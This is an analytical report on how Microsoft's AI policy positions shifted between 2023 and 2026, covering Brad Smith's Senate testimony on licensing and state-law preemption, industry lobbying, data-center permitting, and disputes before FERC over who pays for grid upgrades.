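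Smith addressed state AI laws when answering questions at the Senate Commerce Committee's May 8 hearing, where he also criticized the Diffusion Rule (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). His prepared statement did not discuss those laws or propose licensing or a new regulator. Cruz described a failed California bill, S.B. 1047, as "a California DMV for AI model registration" and asked how much harm a heavy-handed system of prior approval would do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "disastrous." Smith agreed and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels," which he said would slow innovation.

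Smith, who had once offered the driver's license as a model for regulating AI, was now agreeing with a senator who used the licensing office as an insult. The word "including" also means that he was objecting to preapproval in general, not only to fifty state versions of it.

Smith's account of safety had also changed. When Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked who besides Microsoft's product developers had reviewed its Copilot assistant, Smith described a safety board run jointly with OpenAI, a second board inside Microsoft, and teams that attack a product to find its faults. All of these are forms of self-regulation, which he had called insufficient in 2023. Hickenlooper then asked Altman about voluntary testing by independent evaluators. Altman answered favorably, and Smith declined an invitation to add to his answer.

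Smith still supported some rules. He generally favored labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, as he had in 2023, and thought some uses of deepfakes should probably be illegal. He also cited privacy law as a reason for Congress to act. The United States never passed a national privacy law, Europe passed privacy laws twice, and most sizable American companies now follow European rules at home because one system is more efficient than two. "You must do something," he told Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and suggested building on Cruz's "lightweight approach."

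Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked whether anyone disagreed with Altman that a patchwork of state rules would be "quite bad." Nobody did, though Smith's silence is weak evidence of Microsoft's policy. Near the end of the hearing, Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" for the states or some other form of preemption. Smith answered that many details still had to be worked out, but that letting the federal government lead, especially on product safety and reviews before release, would help the industry. His answer was sympathetic to preemption in principle but did not endorse the moratorium, which House Republicans had not yet published.

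### The Financial Times report and INCOMPAS

The claim that Microsoft lobbied for the moratorium comes mainly from the Financial Times, which reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the effort, so the report can't show what Microsoft asked its lobbyists to do, or whether it wanted the full ten years.

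INCOMPAS's role is better documented. This trade association for internet and telecommunications companies counted all four of the companies in the report as members, and its chief executive, the former Republican congressman Chip Pickering, supported the moratorium on the record. Microsoft therefore belonged to a group that was publicly working for the moratorium while Microsoft's own lobbying report mentioned only the tax provisions of H.R. 1, though Pickering's support doesn't show that Microsoft asked for the moratorium.

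Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, disagreed with the ban. The Guardian reported that he told a scientific meeting that same month that regulation can help the field advance and that banning it would hold progress back. A chief scientist does not set a company's lobbying policy, but his comments suggest that the Financial Times report does not fully describe opinion within Microsoft.

### One standard or none

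The argument for preemption is that AI developers sell the same model everywhere, so if each state defines its terms differently, a company may have to change its product for some states or follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. Following the strictest rules would let one state's legislature set policy for people in other states, who did not elect it. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, told the Senate hearing that a data center could become "trapped" in a state whose rules prevented its full use. He added that the uncertainty is harder on newer companies such as his.

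The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* makes a similar argument about startups. The signers asked for a temporary measure to give Congress time to write a national framework. Existing laws would still apply, and federal agencies would continue to operate.

Opponents point out that Congress might never write the framework. A moratorium takes effect at once and removes one of the main pressures on Congress, since companies that no longer face state rules have less reason to want federal ones. It would also stop states from trying out policies that Congress could later copy. Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments* (2025) reports that an organization of state legislators made this point to the White House, saying that state laws had created expertise "where little existed in government."

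The most important point in dispute seems to me to be whether existing law is enough in the meantime. In Microsoft's 2023 white paper, Smith argued that existing law could handle most applications, such as a bank's lending software, but not frontier models, whose abilities even their developers could not fully predict. If he was right, a moratorium without federal rules would do limited damage to ordinary consumer protection but leave the most dangerous systems with the least oversight. TechNet's version would have applied to precisely those systems, although only until national standards arrived.

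Smith's example from privacy law also weakens the argument about cost. American companies dealt with conflicting privacy rules by adopting a strict set almost everywhere, which he called the efficient choice. They may well do the same with state AI laws. The objection that one state would then set national policy remains, but it concerns democracy more than the cost of complying with fifty laws.

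A federal law that set real requirements for frontier models and overrode state laws on the same subject would address much of the criticism from both sides. It would be close to what Microsoft proposed in 2023, with preemption added, whereas the moratorium in H.R. 1 contained only the preemption.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Required before the release of highly capable models | Smith warns against "preapproval requirements" |
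| Federal agency | A new regulator to issue and enforce licenses | No new regulator in Smith's prepared testimony; he supports a role for NIST in standards |
| State law | No request to override it | Smith warns against preapproval by states and is open to a federal lead |
| Chip exports | "A new generation of export controls" | Keep the security standards, drop the caps on friendly countries |
| Data centers | Licensed, with security standards and customer checks | Faster permits and a bigger grid at home; security standards abroad |

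"Reversal" is a fair description of Smith's change on licensing. In 2023 he called it "indispensable" in high-risk cases, and in 2025 he agreed that prior approval would harm the country. Even if he still wanted federal review before release, without a power to block it, that would be weaker than the licensing he described to the Judiciary Committee, which would have let the government block a release.

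The description fits the other subjects less well. Microsoft still wanted export controls in 2025, and its demand that advanced chips sent abroad go only to secure, government-approved data centers closely resembles the licensed data centers it proposed in 2023. Meyer reported that the company was worried about small operators in Asia and the Middle East that don't ask who is renting their machines, the same problem that the customer checks were meant to solve. Microsoft dropped the part of the 2023 plan that would have restricted its own business, and OpenAI's, in the United States.

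Smith's proposals can also be read as a consistent wish for one federal rulebook. In both 2023 and 2025, he addressed them to Washington and wanted American rules that other countries would recognize. In 2023 he pointed to aviation, where shared standards let a plane fly from Brussels to New York without a refit, and in 2025 he spoke of "reciprocity and interoperability." This explains why he would sympathize with preemption, but not why the rulebook became so much thinner. His 2023 plan also didn't depend on overriding the states, since a federal license can exist alongside state law, just as federal approval of a drug often doesn't prevent patients from suing under state law.

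Microsoft's adaptation to a new administration explains more of the record. In 2023 Smith appeared before two senators who wanted licensing, and he praised their framework. In 2025 he appeared before a chairman who despised it, and he praised the chairman's lighter approach and several of Trump's executive orders. Advances in the technology don't easily explain the change, because Smith had predicted in 2023 that the need for regulation would become "increasingly clear" as models grew more capable, and by 2025 they were far more capable.

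Smith might have changed his mind, but his prepared testimony for the 2025 hearing did not explain why. Altman, who had called for licensing a week before Microsoft did, told the hearing that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned "how the world works." If Microsoft had found a flaw in its own proposal, it would have had good reason to describe it, especially to a committee eager to hear it.

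## Electricity and permits for data centers

Microsoft spoke more openly about electricity than about chips or state AI laws. In Senate testimony and filings to federal agencies, it asked for faster permits and a bigger grid, and in January 2026 it promised to cover the cost of the power its data centers use. Some requests from Microsoft and its allies don't fit that promise easily. In November 2025 the company asked to be repaid for money it would spend on grid upgrades, and in 2026 a trade association it belongs to opposed legislation meant to protect other customers from rising power bills.

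### Where the federal government comes in

Local officials and state regulators make most decisions about a new data center, including its site and the retail price of its power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission lines and the charges for using them. It has long set rules for connecting power plants to the grid but has left the connection of large customers to the states, according to Latitude Media.

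Some projects need other federal approvals. A builder that wants to fill a protected wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and a project that needs a federal permit or uses federal land or money may have to go through an environmental review. Transmission lines often need the same reviews. In a post quoted by Power Magazine, Microsoft said that permitting and siting delays can stretch the wait for a new line beyond seven to ten years.

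Air-pollution rules restrict the non-emergency use of backup generators, which often burn diesel. A utility may be able to connect a data center sooner if the operator agrees to draw less power from the grid when supply is short, but many operators could do that only by running their generators.

### What Microsoft asked for

In his written testimony of May 8, 2025, Smith said the country was relying on 50-year-old infrastructure that could not meet demand from AI, new factories and electrification. He asked for more transmission lines and power plants, and for reliable deadlines for federal permits. He also wanted agencies to standardize their procedures, use AI to speed up reviews, and let one lead agency guide each application.

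Smith told the senators that the Army Corps wetlands permit, which can take up to two years, was the "number one challenge," according to S&P Global. He said Microsoft had 872 permit applications pending in more than 40 countries, so it can compare permitting across more countries than most companies can.

He also estimated that the United States would need half a million new electricians over the next decade, and asked Congress to direct existing training funds, apprenticeship money and tax incentives toward them. In his written testimony, he called the shortage of skilled workers "perhaps the single biggest challenge" for data-center expansion. Six months later, Microsoft told FERC that access to power was "the biggest obstacle industrywide," according to *Reply Comments of the National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates* (2025). Both problems are real, but each ranking suited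 its audience, since Congress pays for training and FERC regulates transmission.

Microsoft had already asked the White House in March for faster permits for data centers and energy projects, a stronger grid and better supply chains, according to Axios. Meyer reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted faster permits for transmission lines. The Biden White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) had also recommended speeding up data-center permits. This agreement makes it hard to credit any one company with the policies that followed.

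Microsoft's filing to FERC responded to a proposal from Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in October 2025 directed the commission to consider national rules for connecting "large loads" to the grid. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* generally defines these as customers that need more than 20 megawatts. Microsoft supported standard requirements for the studies utilities do before connecting a customer. It argued that standard requirements would make planning easier and deter speculators, who request grid connections for data centers they may never build.

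Microsoft's position on clean-energy tax credits is much less clear. H.R. 1, the tax and spending law of 2025, ended the credits for new wind and solar projects years earlier than planned. Microsoft had good reason to oppose this, because it still aims to remove more carbon than it emits from 2030. Smith also said in an interview for *Microsoft leader pushes tech industry to 'pay our way'* (O'Brien and Levy, 2026) that the company was investing in carbon-free power. But his Senate testimony, two weeks before the House passed the bill, does not mention the credits. Microsoft's lobbying report mentions only the bill's "tax provisions," which could as easily mean deductions for research spending.

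### The July 2025 order and the two SPEED Acts

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure." It applies mainly to AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and to the power plants, lines and equipment that serve them. Trump told agencies to identify work they could exempt from detailed environmental review, to offer federal land, and to use an existing federal program that tracks and speeds up permits for large projects. He also revoked a Biden order that had tied data centers on federal land to clean power.

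In one instruction, Trump told the Army Corps to consider a nationwide permit for these projects, which would let builders follow standard conditions instead of waiting for an individual wetlands review. This closely matches Smith's complaint to the Senate and may reflect his influence, but the administration already wanted to do what he was asking for.

The order could not change environmental laws, speed up state approvals or connect anyone to the grid. The AI Action Plan, which the White House released the same day, also recommended new exemptions from environmental review, according to the American Public Power Association. Laurie Williams of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, called the growth of data centers an "excuse" for a "fossil bailout agenda" and urged Microsoft and other companies with clean-energy commitments to protect families from higher bills, S&P Global reported.

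The House passed the SPEED Act (H.R. 4776), a broad bill to change permitting law, by 221 to 196 on December 18, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). Microsoft's lobbying reports also list a "SPEED Act", but the bill numbers they give are those of a small transportation bill, not H.R. 4776.

The dates also help rule out H.R. 4776. Its sponsors introduced it on July 25, according to GovInfo, the government's document archive. Microsoft had signed its second-quarter report, which already listed a SPEED Act, four days earlier. Given Smith's testimony, Microsoft may well have supported the broader bill, but this entry is not evidence that the company lobbied for it.

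### The Data Center Coalition

Microsoft did not mention data centers in its own 2025 lobbying reports, but it belongs to the Data Center Coalition, a trade association that lobbies almost entirely on them. Amazon and Google are also members. The coalition spent $123,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, $125,000 in the second and $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets' *Behind the AI boom* (2025). It spent more than $500,000 in the fourth quarter, according to Larreal, Dayak and Lozada's *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*.

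The coalition spent $608,000 on lobbying in the first three quarters, compared with about $6.9 million for Microsoft, whose spending also covered subjects from taxes to high-speed rail. The coalition's quarterly spending roughly quadrupled within the year, as data centers became a national political issue. Larreal and colleagues found that the coalition lobbied the president, the Energy Department and the White House budget office in the fourth quarter.

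The coalition mainly asked FERC for a "more transparent, predictable and uniform approach" to connecting large customers, according to Utility Dive. It also wanted existing agreements to remain in force under any new rules, and data centers without their own power plants to be allowed to buy electricity on the wholesale market. The Data Center Coalition's *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), submitted in May, had addressed the Energy Department's plan to put data centers on federal land.

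The coalition called existing connection rules a patchwork, as AI companies do with state AI laws, but it was much more cautious about the remedy. It asked FERC to respect "the historic balance of federal and state roles," Latitude Media reported, while OpenAI wanted a federal fast lane for projects above 250 megawatts. The industry had practical reasons to be cautious, since data-center companies already had agreements with utilities under state rules and a legal fight over FERC's authority could have delayed new connections.

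### Who pays for the grid

Wright proposed that large customers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they make necessary. Microsoft offered to pay in advance to speed up the work but insisted on being repaid over time for the benefits a new line brings to the rest of the grid, according to Latitude Media.

A data center that pays $100 million for a new line bears the whole cost unless it is repaid. If it is repaid in full, it gets the money back over the years, usually as credits on its transmission charges, and the utility recovers the cost from everyone who uses the grid, including households and the data center itself.

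State consumer advocates, who represent households before regulators, objected to this arrangement. Officials in Maine, Illinois and Ohio told FERC that credits would defeat the purpose of making data centers pay 100 percent, according to NASUCA, the advocates' national association. Utilities disliked Wright's proposal because they earn a return on lines they finance themselves. Many would rather build the upgrades and spread the cost across all customers.

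Microsoft's argument is reasonable up to a point, because some upgrades do make the grid more reliable for everyone. Ohio's consumer advocate would allow an exception where the large customer demonstrates a net public benefit. In practice, then, they disagree partly about who has to prove the benefit, and it seems fairer to put that burden on the company that needs the line.

Even a data center that pays for all its wires can raise other people's bills. Suppose a region buys 100 units of generating capacity at $10 each. Then a data center arrives, and the region has to buy 110 units at $12 each. The data center pays $120 for its 10 units, but everyone else's cost for the same 100 units rises from $1,000 to $1,200. O'Brien and Levy reported that something like this was happening on the mid-Atlantic grid, where data centers had been pushing up bills since at least June 2025. Consumer advocates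 there and elsewhere also complain that utilities keep their contracts with data centers confidential, so outsiders can't check who is paying.

In January 2026 Microsoft responded with a plan called Community-First AI Infrastructure. It said it would ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates "high enough to cover the electricity costs for our datacenters," including the cost of equipment built to serve them, according to Power Magazine. It also promised to work with utilities early on grid expansion, and made commitments on water, jobs, local taxes and training. Smith wrote that asking the public to pay added electricity costs for AI would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic" when tech companies were so profitable, SpaceDaily reported.

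This is a clear commitment on wires and substations, but it is consistent with the November filing only if repayment is limited to the benefit other customers receive. It addresses the price of generating capacity less directly. New supply would help, and Smith pointed to a 150-megawatt solar farm in Wisconsin, though solar adds little at night.

Microsoft and six other companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March. The pledge goes further than asking companies to pay for upgrades, because it also calls on them to supply the power their data centers need, according to NOTUS. But Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) pointed out that the pledge is not binding and contains no specific new policies.

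Money does not resolve every local objection, because opponents also worry about water, farmland and noise. Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group, wants the state to stop approving data centers until it has a plan to regulate them. Smith told O'Brien and Levy that he supported a statewide electricity plan but did not think Microsoft's project should wait for it.

### The promise in practice

Wisconsin has since become a test of Microsoft's promise. State regulators can't make the American Transmission Company, which owns the lines, charge a data center the full cost of what the company builds to serve it. Only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can fully protect other customers from those costs, according to the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. In 2026 the transmission company and a local utility, We Energies, asked FERC to approve special agreements for Microsoft's site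 in Mount Pleasant.

In August, Microsoft objected that the two companies had negotiated the agreements without it and that nothing in them would stop We Energies from passing costs on to households, Utility Dive reported. Microsoft also raised two objections that protect its own interests: that large customers could pay twice, and that a fee for leaving early would give the transmission company a windfall. The utilities replied that the agreements would prevent cost shifts. State regulators called the agreements an improvement but inadequate.

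Microsoft's objection to the exit fee in Wisconsin seems to be about the amount rather than the risk of an abandoned project. In Nevada, the company proposed that large customers pay the full cost of their infrastructure, with a final charge if they leave early, according to Utility Dive. Microsoft has also sided with other customers on the cost of new transmission lines. With Google and Meta, it opposed a request by Midwestern utilities to suspend competitive bidding on transmission projects for five years (Kirkland, 2026, *AI industry rejects utility effort to restrict competition*).

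FERC has moved more slowly than Wright wanted. He had asked for a final national rule by the end of April 2026. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, to write clear rules for data centers located beside power plants, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). In June 2026, instead of issuing a final national rule, the commission told grid operators to justify or change their rules on large customers, including how they prevent cost shifts. It later gave them until mid-November to respond.

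### The GRID Act and the Ratepayer Protection Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose AI licensing framework Smith endorsed in 2023, want stronger guarantees. Their GRID Act (S. 3852) would require new data centers to build their own generating capacity. Utilities have pointed out that if a 500-megawatt plant beside a 500-megawatt data center fails, the data center immediately draws on the grid, so the grid must be large enough to serve it anyway. Requiring data centers to disconnect completely from the grid would avoid this, but they would then need far more backup power.

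It is unclear whether Microsoft lobbied on the GRID Act. Cama (2026), in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, found the bill in more than a dozen lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026. Cama also named Microsoft among the technology companies that disclosed lobbying on data-center legislation, but did not say which bill. Microsoft's own report for that quarter does not mention data centers, so Cama's statement may rest on a filing by one of the company's outside firms.

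The Data Center Coalition's position on a milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, is better documented. The bill would direct state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the new generation they need. A House committee approved it in July 2026. The coalition opposed the latest version after lawmakers narrowed it to data centers, leaving out other large electricity users. That is a fair complaint, since a large factory can raise its neighbors' bills in the same way. But Microsoft had already promised to pay such costs voluntarily, and the bill would not force states to require it.
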